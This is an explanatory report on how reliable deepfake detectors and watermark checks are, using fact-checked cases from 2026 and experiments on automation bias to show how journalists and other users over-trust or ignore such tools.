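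### What a score of 70% means

Many detectors return a percentage. A score of 70% means a 70% chance that the file is synthetic only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the files with that score are synthetic. A developer can check calibration only on a particular collection of files, and the result may not hold for others.

Suppose a developer tests a detector on a collection in which half the files are synthetic and finds that, among files that score 70%, there are seven fakes for every three genuine files. A newsroom then uses the detector on material of which 5% is synthetic. The newsroom has 19 genuine files for every fake, where the developer had one, so among files that score 70% there are now 57 genuine files for every seven fakes. The chance that a file with that score is synthetic is 7 in 64, or about 11%.

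Even the 11% figure is right only if fakes and genuine files get the same scores in the newsroom as they did in the developer's test. If the newsroom's fakes come from a newer generator, or its genuine pictures have passed through three platforms, the figure may be wrong. A newsroom could check by recording each file's score and what its checkers eventually established about it, but it would need many files and would have to start again after each update to the detector.

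A detector's percentage doesn't measure how much of a picture is false. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025) points out that a reporter can learn very little from a result such as "70 percent human" about which elements somebody altered. A photographer who corrected the colours with AI software and a propagandist who added a weapon could get the same score.

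Fact-checkers nevertheless quote these numbers in their published work. In September 2026 the American site Lead Stories examined a video of an airliner spinning across a wet runway. Its article, *FAKE Video Shows Airplane Spinning Wildly On Runway Accident* (2026), reports that Hive Moderation, a commercial detector, rated the video 73.1% likely to be AI-made. The decimal place suggests more precision than the number can have. Lead Stories also had much better evidence. A copy posted on TikTok two days before the one it was checking had a label disclosing AI-generated media, and workers the plane seemed to run over came out unharmed.

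Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows A Ship Swamped By A Massive Wave* (8 October 2026) reports results from two detectors. Hive gave the video 81.1%, and Sightengine gave a still image from it 99%. Readers can't combine these figures, because different tools produced them from different files. A reverse image search was more useful, since it found an Instagram copy from March with an AI label and a caption that called the footage AI-generated.

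Fact-checkers have an advantage because they mostly examine posts that have already aroused suspicion. Fakes are common among such posts, so a score of 73.1% may be close to the actual probability that a post is fake. The same score on a clip that has just reached a breaking-news desk could easily be a false alarm.

### Why a missing watermark proves little

Watermark detectors raise few false alarms, but they miss every fake without a watermark. Suppose a detector can read a watermark in 40% of the fakes that reach a newsroom, and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 genuine files. If the newsroom checks 1,000 files and 50 are fake, the detector will flag 20 of the fakes and very likely none of the genuine files. A positive result is then more than 99% likely to be correct, but a negative result only lowers the chance that a file is fake from 5% to about 3%.

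Two photographs of Senator McConnell from July 2026 illustrate what a detector's result does and does not show. He had gone into hospital in June and had made few public appearances since. An account on X posted the fake on 7 July. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, describes running it through OpenAI's own checking tool, which found a SynthID watermark. The fact-checking site Snopes also found the watermark, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*.

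People had taken screenshots of the picture and shared it on several platforms, but SynthID is part of the image data and can survive that. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* explains that OpenAI had only begun using SynthID in May. If the hoaxer had used a generator without a watermark, Payne would have had to rely on the waxy skin, the tangled tubes and the lack of credible news reports.

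The genuine photograph, which McConnell's office released on 12 July, shows him in a rehabilitation centre with his wife, holding a newspaper. Users on X said that it was AI-generated or dated from 2023, and Grok repeated the claim about 2023. In *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, McCullough (2026) reports a thorough check of the photograph for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Matthew Stamm, a forensics researcher at Drexel University, analysed the pixels and found no evidence of AI. Hany Farid's team found none in the faces, lighting or shading. OpenAI's and Google's tools did not detect their companies' marks, and McCullough found no copy of the photograph from before 12 July.

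A genuine photograph would be expected to produce all of these results, but a good fake from a generator without a watermark might too. No number of negative results could therefore prove that the real photograph was genuine, although one positive result had been enough to expose the fake. The newspaper was better evidence, because its layout matched that day's Washington Post sports section. Stamm said the best thing would be to look for other photographs, but the senator's office was the only source.

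Critics of the photograph manufactured evidence that it was AI-generated. They circulated an apparent close-up of the newspaper, full of garbled letters of the sort AI produces. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear*, found that AI had made the close-up and that enlarging the real photograph shows only blurred text.

A positive watermark result is also only as reliable as the tool that reads the watermark. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. She was composed in a version the homeland security secretary had posted less than an hour earlier. *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) reports that Gemini gave inconsistent answers when reporters asked whether the White House picture contained a SynthID watermark. A checker who uses a chatbot to look for a watermark should therefore ask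 more than once.

A provenance record is useful in the opposite case, since it can connect a genuine photograph to a camera, but a missing record is equally weak evidence. Schellmann and colleagues describe a news organisation that tried to keep C2PA records attached to its own photographs. Its import software stripped them out until the organisation persuaded the supplier to fix it. When the archive moved to a new cloud system, staff thought for a while that this was removing the records too. It wasn't, but the publishing system still didn't support C2PA, so readers received the photographs without any record.

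News organisations give photographers working in hostile places cameras without C2PA, because the authorities might use the data to track them. Schellmann and Kshirsagar observe that the most dangerous reporting then looks the least verified. A checker who treated a missing C2PA record as suspicious would therefore tend to doubt the pictures that were riskiest to take.

### Disputed pictures from March 2026

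At the start of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, several genuine news photographs were called fake. CBC illustrated its report on the death of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, with a photograph of two women crying and holding his portrait. A parody account asked Grok about it, and Grok replied that the image appeared synthetic and that CBC had given no source. CEDMO's *Canadian broadcaster did not publish AI-generated image after Khamenei’s death*, a fact-check by the news agency AFP, shows that both statements were wrong. CBC had credited Reuters and the Iranian agency WANA, and the picture was in Reuters's online library under the photographer's name. A CBC spokeswoman said Reuters had confirmed the metadata was authentic.

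Grok's answer had no identifiable basis beyond the look of the picture ("Real mourning looks different"). The evidence that the photograph was authentic came from records that a chatbot could not see in the image. Those records are only as reliable as Reuters's own checks, though, and AFP got no reply from the photographer. Publication by the Guardian and other outlets added little evidence, because they had received the picture from the same agency.

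On 9 March the New York Times published Arash Khamooshi's photograph of a large crowd in Tehran celebrating the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as his father's successor. An X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute claimed to have found signs of manipulation, including suspiciously even noise and flags that seemed copied and pasted. In TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation*, Times spokesperson Nicole Taylor called the photograph "a genuine image" and said the analysis was "dishonestly based on a re-posted version of the originally published image".

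anlen and Alimardani (2026), in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, explain what had gone wrong. The account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, complete with the buttons around the picture. One of its methods, error level analysis, saves an image again and maps how much each area changes, because an edited area may change differently from the rest. In a screenshot, the new compression leaves patterns of its own that have nothing to do with whether the original is authentic. The thread still had more than 600,000 views.

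The Times had an obvious interest in defending its picture, but anyone could check the point about the screenshot. That point rebuts the evidence against the photograph but doesn't prove the photograph genuine. A second photographer's pictures are more useful for that, as anlen and Alimardani show with another case. An X user had posted "heatmaps" as proof that Erfan Kouchari's photographs of a bombed square in Tehran were AI-generated. Two experts thought the heatmaps were fake. More importantly, Hamid Vakili had photographed the same scene seconds later from a different position. The two photographers worked for the same agency, so they were not fully independent, but Vakili's pictures supported Kouchari's more than any forensic score could have.

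The third picture from that month was partly real. It showed a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet, and some media outlets published it. *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, 2026), a fact-check by AFP, reports that the pilot had only four fingers on each hand and that the file contained a SynthID watermark. A newsroom relying only on those two findings would have called the scene a fabrication. But a video of the same scene had been circulating since 2 March, satellite images confirmed the location, and Kuwait had reportedly shot down three US warplanes by mistake that day. AFP also found an earlier, blurry version of the picture on Telegram, which AI tools judged to be real, so somebody had probably used Google's AI to sharpen it.

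The watermark result was correct, and the encounter had happened. The AI had invented details, such as the pilot's features, that the blurry version didn't contain. The scene, the composition and the face each need a separate judgment of real or fake. Researchers also define "fake" differently. Yu and colleagues include AI enhancement, while von Stryk and Keuper call a picture fake only if a generative model made up its content, so whether a sharpened face counts under their definition is debatable.

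How much an enhancement matters depends on what the picture is supposed to prove. The detail added to the pilot's picture hardly affects the report that he landed in Kuwait. A picture of a fire near Erbil airport in Iraq also carried SynthID, but its fire and smoke column were far larger than in the original, which made the damage look greater. In January, after federal agents shot Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, somebody enhanced a grainy frame from a genuine video. Pretti was holding a phone, but some people who saw the enhanced version thought it was a weapon. A detector that flagged all three pictures would have been right each time, but a checker would still have had to find the originals to learn what the AI had changed.

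## Automation bias: following the tool and missing what it misses

A checker who already has a detector's answer may not make the effort to find a picture's original. Automation bias means relying on a tool's output more than its reliability warrants, instead of checking for oneself. The psychologist Linda Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, describes it as the "use of automation as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut.

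Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, somebody acts on the tool's wrong output. For instance, a detector flags a bystander's genuine video of a fire as fake, and the editor drops it without calling the bystander, whose phone number is on hand. In an omission error, somebody overlooks a problem because the tool did not report it. For instance, the detector passes a synthetic clip of the same fire, so the newsroom runs it without looking for the account that posted it first.

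These terms come from research on cockpits, where an alarm either sounds or doesn't, and they fit detectors imperfectly. An editor who publishes a fake because a detector rated it "2% likely to be AI" has both overlooked a problem and acted on a wrong answer.

### How to tell it from other effects

A checker who makes a mistake by following a tool is not necessarily biased. If fakes are common and an editor has no quick way to learn more, it is reasonable to drop a flagged clip, even if the clip turns out to be genuine. But an editor who drops a clip because of a flag alone when fakes are rare gives the flag far too much weight.

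Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has seen, even an arbitrary one. Suppose a checker thinks a clip is 20% likely to be fake, sees a detector's score of 80% and settles on 50%. That may be anchoring, though sensibly averaging the two opinions would give the same answer. Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept whatever fits one's expectations. An editor who already distrusts a source may readily accept a detector's flag on its video, but would accept a sceptical post on X just as readily.

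A researcher can measure the tool's effect by comparing decisions made with and without it on items where the tool is wrong. Here are invented results for two similar groups of checkers who judge the same 200 clips.

| | Errors without the detector | Errors with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 160 clips that the detector gets right | 32 | 8 |
| 40 clips that the detector gets wrong | 12 | 22 |
| **All 200 clips** | **44** | **30** |

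The detector prevents 24 errors and adds ten. Checkers made 22 errors on the clips it got wrong, but they would have made about 12 of those without it. A researcher with no comparison group might blame the detector for all 22. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports the same pattern in a task where people looked for conflicts between aircraft. People with an aid were more accurate than people without one when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong.

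The comparison measures the tool's influence, and a tool that deserves some trust will have some influence. The extra errors are a bias only if the checkers had better evidence within reach and didn't use it. A researcher can rule out confirmation bias by including wrong outputs that contradict what people expected. To rule out anchoring, the researcher can show another group the same numbers and tell them they are random.

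### Students in a simulated cockpit

The founding experiment, published in 1999 by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, met the condition about better evidence simply by telling 80 students that the instruments in a basic flight simulator were always right. Skitka describes the method in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marker.

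Half of the students had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes. Across 100 events in eight flights, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
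| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | none given |
| **Correct responses to all 100 events** | **88.7** | **83.7** |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it, and followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them. But the aid raised the overall score, because it was right far more often than wrong. An organisation that looked only at total accuracy would have concluded that the aid worked, and might never have noticed the new errors.

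The two groups can be compared directly on missed events but not on wrong instructions, because students without the aid had no instructions to follow. Still, a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that every one of those instructions was wrong.

Students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive trust in its accuracy doesn't explain the result. Those who said afterwards that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

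In a later experiment, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine being a pilot whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other. Each question included how often each source was right. The students mostly chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka inferred that people in the simulator had failed to look at the other instruments, rather than looking and discounting them. The inference is reasonable, but choosing on paper is much easier than flying, and the students were given evidence that a newsroom fact-checker usually has to work to obtain.

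Professional pilots made the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco on which a warning system gave a false message of an engine fire. Before the flight, researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs that would indicate a real fire, but virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire, much as most journalists know that one source isn't enough.

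### Two-person crews

If one person stops looking, a second might catch the mistake. Skitka tested this with 144 students; 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the instruments. The pilot also worked the joystick and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot did multiplication problems in place of a real co-pilot's other duties.

Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, they would both miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. An improvement that large would probably have shown up in the results, so the second person was not an independent check. Both people were looking at the same display, with the same aid at the top, and each could assume that the other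 person or the computer was monitoring it.

A sub-editor who receives a clip with the note "detector: clear" is in a similar position. The co-pilots were students who also had sums to do. An experienced editor might catch more if looking for mistakes were their only job, but few people on a busy desk have only one job.

The experiment also varied the instructions. Students told beforehand about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the usual briefing. Students told that they must verify everything followed 3.31, which was not reliably better than the usual briefing. Adding the word "Verify" to every message from the aid made no difference. Nothing reduced the number of missed events. That makes some sense, since a warning about wrong instructions can make people doubt a message, but they have no message to doubt when the aid fails to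 announce an event.

### The role of attention

In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attribute both kinds of error to how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete for attention, people shift it away from the one that a tool seems to be handling. In the simulator, the joystick needed constant attention and the gauges only occasional attention, so students with an aid neglected the gauges. Parasuraman and Manzey add that a person may look directly at the contradictory reading and still not take it in.

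Their review found the problem among experts and beginners, and in teams and individuals. It also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Skitka's briefing about the two kinds of error is only a partial exception, since the students who heard it still followed more than a third of the wrong instructions.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether deadlines make automation bias worse. They would be expected to, because they leave less attention to divide. A reporter in the first minutes after an explosion may be writing a headline, watching a rival's feed and waiting for a call back. If a detector has already passed a clip, that clip is the obvious thing to stop thinking about.

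### Pathologists with ten seconds

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, a task pathologists do routinely and usually by eye.

Each participant judged 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, judged the same 20 with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a real model, which was very accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest.

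Rosbach and colleagues counted a case of automation bias when an expert had been right alone, saw a wrong AI estimate and changed to a wrong answer. "Right" meant on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. They also measured how far each person moved towards the AI:

weight on the AI = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

Here "own" is the estimate the person made alone. Someone who said 20% alone, saw an AI estimate of 40% and ended at 30% scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the person ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its answer.

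| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error, with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Right answers that became wrong with the AI | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average weight on the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI improved the estimates overall. Harmful changes made up about 7% of judgements both with and without time pressure, but the answers in those cases were further from the truth when the experts were hurried. The experts also relied on the AI more under time pressure, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017).

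Rosbach and colleagues describe the larger errors but don't test the difference statistically, and each average comes from 19 cases that varied widely. A rough calculation from the spread they report puts the standard error of the difference at about six points, so the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The 7% is a share of all the judgements people made with the AI, including those where the AI was right and this error couldn't occur, so the rate among the remaining cases must be higher. But some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI, because people don't give exactly the same estimate two weeks apart. Nobody judged the images twice without the AI, so we can't tell how many.

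In 29 other cases, the AI turned a wrong answer into a right one. So when it led experts to cross the 25% line, it made their answers wrong slightly more often than it made them right. The average error still fell because it also reflects the many estimates that moved without crossing the line. A newsroom's decision to publish also depends on a threshold, so a detector that improves checkers' estimates on average could still fail to improve what they publish.

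The greater reliance on the AI may not have been a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a weight of about half is generally reasonable for independent advice given in good faith, and both 0.48 and 0.54 are close to that. The better evidence of bias is that experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though less strongly. Reliance was lower among more experienced participants but higher among those who felt more confident while using the AI, so an editor can take little reassurance from a checker's confidence.

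### Puzzles against a timer

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They gave members of the public logic puzzles that involved choosing a medicine for a sick alien, based on its symptoms and a set of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people adopted.

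In one experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with timers on the screen in alternate blocks. When the recommendation appeared with the puzzle, over-reliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.13). Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked with timers kept working fast after the timers disappeared, so they ran a second experiment in which each of 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with timers or without.

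| Separate groups | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Accuracy with the AI's advice first | 77% | 74% |
| Over-reliance with the advice first | 41% | 59% |
| Over-reliance when people answered before seeing the advice | 36% | 44% |
| Seconds per puzzle with the advice first | 76 | 41 |

When people saw the AI's advice first, time pressure increased over-reliance by 18 points (p = 0.008) but reduced accuracy by only three points, compared with 15 for people without any AI. The advice made people more likely to repeat its mistakes, but it also prevented most of the accuracy loss caused by rushing.

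Some of the over-reliance may have been harmless, because an inferior medicine still earned half a point and anyone who checked it against the rules would have found that it worked. Swaroop and colleagues also didn't subtract cases where people without AI would have picked the same medicine, so the 59% includes some errors that the AI did not cause. The difference between the groups is more informative than either figure alone.

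### Why the results differ

Time pressure affected the pathologists and the puzzle-solvers differently. Pathologists estimate tumour cells at a glance, so they could still use most of their usual method in ten seconds. People took well over a minute to solve a puzzle without a timer, so they could finish one in 41 seconds only by skipping some of the reasoning. Checking a clip is more like solving a puzzle, because a deadline forces fact-checkers to skip whole steps, such as calling the person who filmed it.

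The two experiments also differed in whether they rewarded speed. Swaroop and colleagues asked people to treat as many aliens as possible and gave a $3 bonus to the best performer in each condition, so accepting the AI's answer gave people more time for the next puzzle. The pathologists had 20 images to judge however fast they worked. Newsrooms reward speed too, and a checker who accepts a detector's answer can move on to the next clip.

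It also matters when time runs short. Swaroop and colleagues summarise work by Cao and others in which people answered first and then saw the AI's answer. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less. In research by Rastogi and others, giving people more time reduced the influence of an AI prediction. Both results probably occur because people in a hurry stay with whatever answer came first. If a newsroom's software scans files as they arrive, the detector's answer comes first.

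Following the tool more often can also improve performance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes an experiment by Rice and Keller with a highly reliable aid. Given enough time, people tended to overrule the aid and did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply and did as well or better. The 2013 study found that time pressure helped less when the target was easy to spot, which is when people's own judgement is most useful.

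Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people plan missile strikes using software. Under time pressure, participants used the software more often but didn't significantly change how they solved the problem. Only checking a tool less leads to automation bias, and people can use a tool more often without checking it less.

These experiments suggest that a deadline makes people rely on a tool more when they see its answer first, checking takes effort, and speed is rewarded. Breaking news meets all three conditions. But none of the participants was judging whether a news picture was real, so experiments with deepfake detectors provide more direct evidence.

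### When deferring is the sensible choice

Some of what looks like bias may be sensible, because checking takes time and finds few errors when the tool is nearly always right. In Skitka's simulator, a student who followed the aid on everything would have got 88 of the 100 events right, which is better than the students without an aid and almost the same as those who had one.

A deadline strengthens this argument because it makes time for checking harder to spare. A rational person should then check less, so greater reliance under time pressure doesn't prove greater bias. Haste made sense for the puzzle-solvers who got advice first, since they were competing on volume. At their average times and scores, they would have earned about 22 points in 20 minutes with the timer and 12 without it.

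The earlier calculation about waiting also applies to an editor with a detector. With a 10% chance of a fake and a loss of 200 units from publishing one, a ten-minute check that catches 80% of fakes saves 16 units on average and causes a loss of 10. If the editor first runs the clip through a detector that flags 90% of fakes and 10% of genuine clips, and the clip passes, the chance that it is fake falls to 1.2%. The check would then save only about 2 units, so the editor should publish without it, even though this will occasionally mean publishing a fake.

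That conclusion depends on the editor being right about the detector. B-Free caught only 36% of the fakes in the tests by Yu and colleagues, and a pass from a detector like that would lower the chance of a fake to just 6.8%. The check would then save about 11 units, slightly more than it costs.

| The clip has passed | Chance that it is fake | Saving from a check | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
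| Detector catches 90% of fakes | 1.2% | 2 | 10 |
| Detector catches 36% of fakes | 6.8% | 11 | 10 |
| Detector catches 90%, and a phone call is enough | 1.2% | 2 | 0.5 |

An editor who trusts a vendor's figures could therefore skip a worthwhile check. Makers of fakes also have a reason to run drafts through public detectors and post whichever version passes. When they do, a detector's average record overstates its performance on the most carefully prepared clips.

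Deferring makes even less sense when checking is easy. The students needed only to glance at a gauge, and no plausible saving of effort justifies following a wrong instruction four times in six. In a newsroom, a half-minute phone call that settles the matter is worth making even when a very good detector has found no problem, as the last row of the table shows. The pathologists had no better instrument to consult, so it is harder to call their reliance a failure.

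How much people rely on a tool should also depend on circumstances, such as how much time they have to check it. Swaroop and colleagues found that people kept the habits they had formed under time pressure even after the timers were gone. The researchers could also predict from the first half of a session who would over-rely on the tool in the second half. A fact-checker who learns to trust the detector on busy days may keep trusting it as much when there is more time to check.

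An editor who has ten minutes and publishes whatever the detector passes may be making the best use of that time, but no longer catches the errors the detector misses. A newsroom that saves time this way can't count the editor's approval as a second check.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

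Skitka's results suggest that being aware of automation bias only partly protects against it. Students who knew about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many unannounced events. A newsroom that trained its staff in the spirit of Article 14 might therefore drop fewer genuine videos because of false flags, but still publish the fakes its detector misses.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checking matters because Skitka's pairs, who shared a display, did no better than individuals.

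These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Most fact-checking tools will stay outside Article 14 even then. Annex III covers areas such as hiring, credit, policing and border control, but not journalism. It does include systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but the test is what the provider intends the system for. A detector is intended to assess files, so it falls outside that category even though a false alarm on a campaign video might influence voters.

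The same software could fall under the rule if a different customer bought it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal listed tools that police use to detect deepfakes as high-risk. The final Act dropped that entry but covers AI that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. A company that sold its detector to police for that purpose would probably have to design it with automation bias in mind, but it could sell a newsroom a version without those safeguards to use on the same video.

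## How journalists and other people behave with deepfake detectors

Aircraft alarms and logic puzzles have clear right answers, but journalists may have to judge a video when its source doesn't pick up the phone and a rival has already published. *Dungeons & Deepfakes* (2024) reports how 24 US journalists handled such situations in a role-playing game created by researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology and the University of Mississippi.

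### Breaking news as a role-playing game

The researchers simulated breaking news using the format of Dungeons & Dragons, in which one person describes a situation, the players decide what to do, and that person tells them what happens next. A journalist received a video that was hard to authenticate and could call contacts, look for context or use DeFake, a detector the researchers had built for journalists. The journalist then decided what to publish and when. DeFake's results could not always be trusted, because the researchers wanted to know how an unreliable detector affects verification.

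Scott Morgan, a radio reporter, played an early version of the game in 2020 and describes it in South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*. Saniat Javid Sohrawardi, one of DeFake's main engineers, ran the game and asked him to imagine being an editor at a large news agency. In the scenario, a colleague had found a tweet announcing that Elon Musk was stepping down as head of Tesla, with a video attached.

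Morgan first confirmed that the tweet came from Musk's verified account. He couldn't reach Musk or Tesla's press contact, and an acquaintance at the company knew nothing about it. The supposed successor's account had posted only one tweet, which made him suspicious. The announcement had received 3,000 views in 15 minutes. Morgan could publish the story as real, publish it as fake or publish nothing. He held the story but said he would tweet that the report was unverified and that his newsroom was looking into it.

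Then another tweet from Musk's account blamed a hacker, and Tesla's shares fell by 5%. Sohrawardi pressed Morgan, who agreed to report the hack. Morgan was right, but he still hadn't spoken to anyone who could confirm it. The scenario is hard because the account really was Musk's, so the usual check on the source was misleading.

The other two scenarios involved possibly fake videos of Anthony Fauci speaking about Covid-19 and of Joe Biden's former campaign manager. Morgan had already found the circumstances odd when he ran DeFake on these videos. It rated them as probably fake, which matched his suspicions.

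### What the 24 journalists did

Journalists in the full study generally started with ordinary sourcing, such as contacting people they already knew, according to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists*. They tended to turn to DeFake, a detection tool, when they ran into obstacles such as a shortage of time. They checked more thoroughly when a video could have a large social or political impact. A few relied on the tool too much, especially when its result matched their first impression.

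Because they used the detector late, most of them probably had an opinion before they saw its result, which may have protected them from its mistakes. In a study by Swaroop and colleagues, people solving puzzles followed fewer bad recommendations when they gave their own answer first. But a journalist who runs the detector because nobody has returned a call has little else to weigh the result against. Deadlines therefore lead journalists to use the tool when they are least able to notice that it is wrong.

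What people say about a tool is weak evidence of how they will use it. Journalists had not expected to behave as they did. In 2020, the South Carolina broadcaster SCETV reported that reporters and editors had told the team designing DeFake that they did not intend to let software make their final decisions. The pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning also gave the right answer in a questionnaire.

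It is reasonable for journalists to become more confident when a detector agrees with their own judgement, but they go wrong if they become much more confident than the result justifies and stop checking. Suppose a journalist thinks a clip is 70% likely to be genuine and runs it through B-Free, which passed 97% of genuine pictures but also 64% of fakes in the tests by Yu and colleagues. A pass raises the probability to only 78%, which leaves a more than one in five chance that the clip is fake, even though the journalist now has a reassuring result to show an editor.

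### How far the game resembles a newsroom

A study of twenty-four people can reveal patterns of behaviour but can't measure how common they are, so "a few" participants can't be converted into an error rate for the profession. The study also didn't compare them with similar journalists who had no detector, so it can't show how many mistakes the tool caused or prevented.

Players also know they are in an exercise about deepfakes. Morgan said this made him more suspicious than he would have been at work, and Sohrawardi considered presenting the scenarios differently so that later players would not see warning signs so quickly. A suspicious player will be slower to accept a detector's pass and quicker to accept its flag. The game also can't fully reproduce the pressure to accept material as real, since nobody loses a real scoop. The journalists used only one tool, and some may have used it out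 of politeness because it came from the people running the game.

The team has since worked with 11 Bangladeshi journalists and 30 US intelligence analysts, according to the University of Zurich's *Towards an All-in-One Media Forensics Tool* (2026). Bangladesh is a harder test. *Digital manipulation*, an opinion article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, says most deepfake detectors work poorly in Bangla, which makes viral videos in the language difficult to verify quickly. Across the American and Bangladeshi sessions, Sohrawardi found that time pressure, the impact of a story and explicit suspicion of a video all affected how journalists used the tool. He also saw automation bias and confirmation bias, which are hard to tell apart when a result fits a journalist's first impression.

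Sohrawardi then turned the game into a training program in which AI writes the scenarios and the learner works through the checks. A small pilot suggested that the program is workable but needs refinement. No one has yet shown that people who practise this way make fewer mistakes at work. Skitka's students still followed many wrong instructions after a briefing about automation bias, but they had only heard about the errors. A game might work better because players can make an error and see its consequences.

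Matthew Wright, another member of the team, now recommends checking videos in roughly the order most players chose. In the University of Mississippi's *Journalism Dean Works to Help Newsrooms Spot AI-Generated Fakes* (2026), he advises journalists to slow down and consider the context, then look for other viewpoints and ask the person shown in the video. He would analyse the file itself only after that. A newsroom that scans every file on arrival reverses this order, but gets an early warning about some fakes.

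### Ignoring a model that is right

Members of the public who use detectors often have the opposite problem. They ignore good advice.

In a large experiment published in 2022, Matthew Groh and colleagues showed people videos and asked how certain they were that each was a deepfake. They then saw a detection model's prediction and could revise their answers. With the prediction, participants were more accurate than either people or the model alone. But when the model was wrong, its prediction often made their answers worse. The fakes came from an earlier generation of software, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the pattern of responses is still informative.

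*Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2024) reports that participants revised their answers only 24% of the time and switched between "real" and "fake" only 12% of the time, a willingness it calls surprisingly low. But nobody needs to switch when the model agrees with them, so the 12% should be compared with how often they disagreed. Suppose people judge 70 of 100 videos correctly, a model judges 80 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They would then disagree on 38 videos, and if people switched only after disagreements, 12 switches would be about a third of those cases.

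| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person is right at first** | 56 | 14 |
| **Person is wrong at first** | 24 | 6 |

The person and the model disagree about 38 videos. An ideal user would switch to the model's answer on the 24 where it is right and keep their own answer on the other 14. Twelve switches would be half the ideal number, even if all twelve were improvements. The person would still be relying on the model too little, but the shortfall is less extreme than one would think from the raw percentage.

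Groh's participants clearly had some sense of when to trust the model. They beat its score, so they must have corrected its mistakes more often than they rejected its right answers. In another experiment, by Boyd and colleagues, people did not beat the model. Josephs and colleagues report that participants were 63% accurate, even though they had access to a model that was 90% accurate. They must have rejected the model's correct answer on at least 27 of every 100 items.

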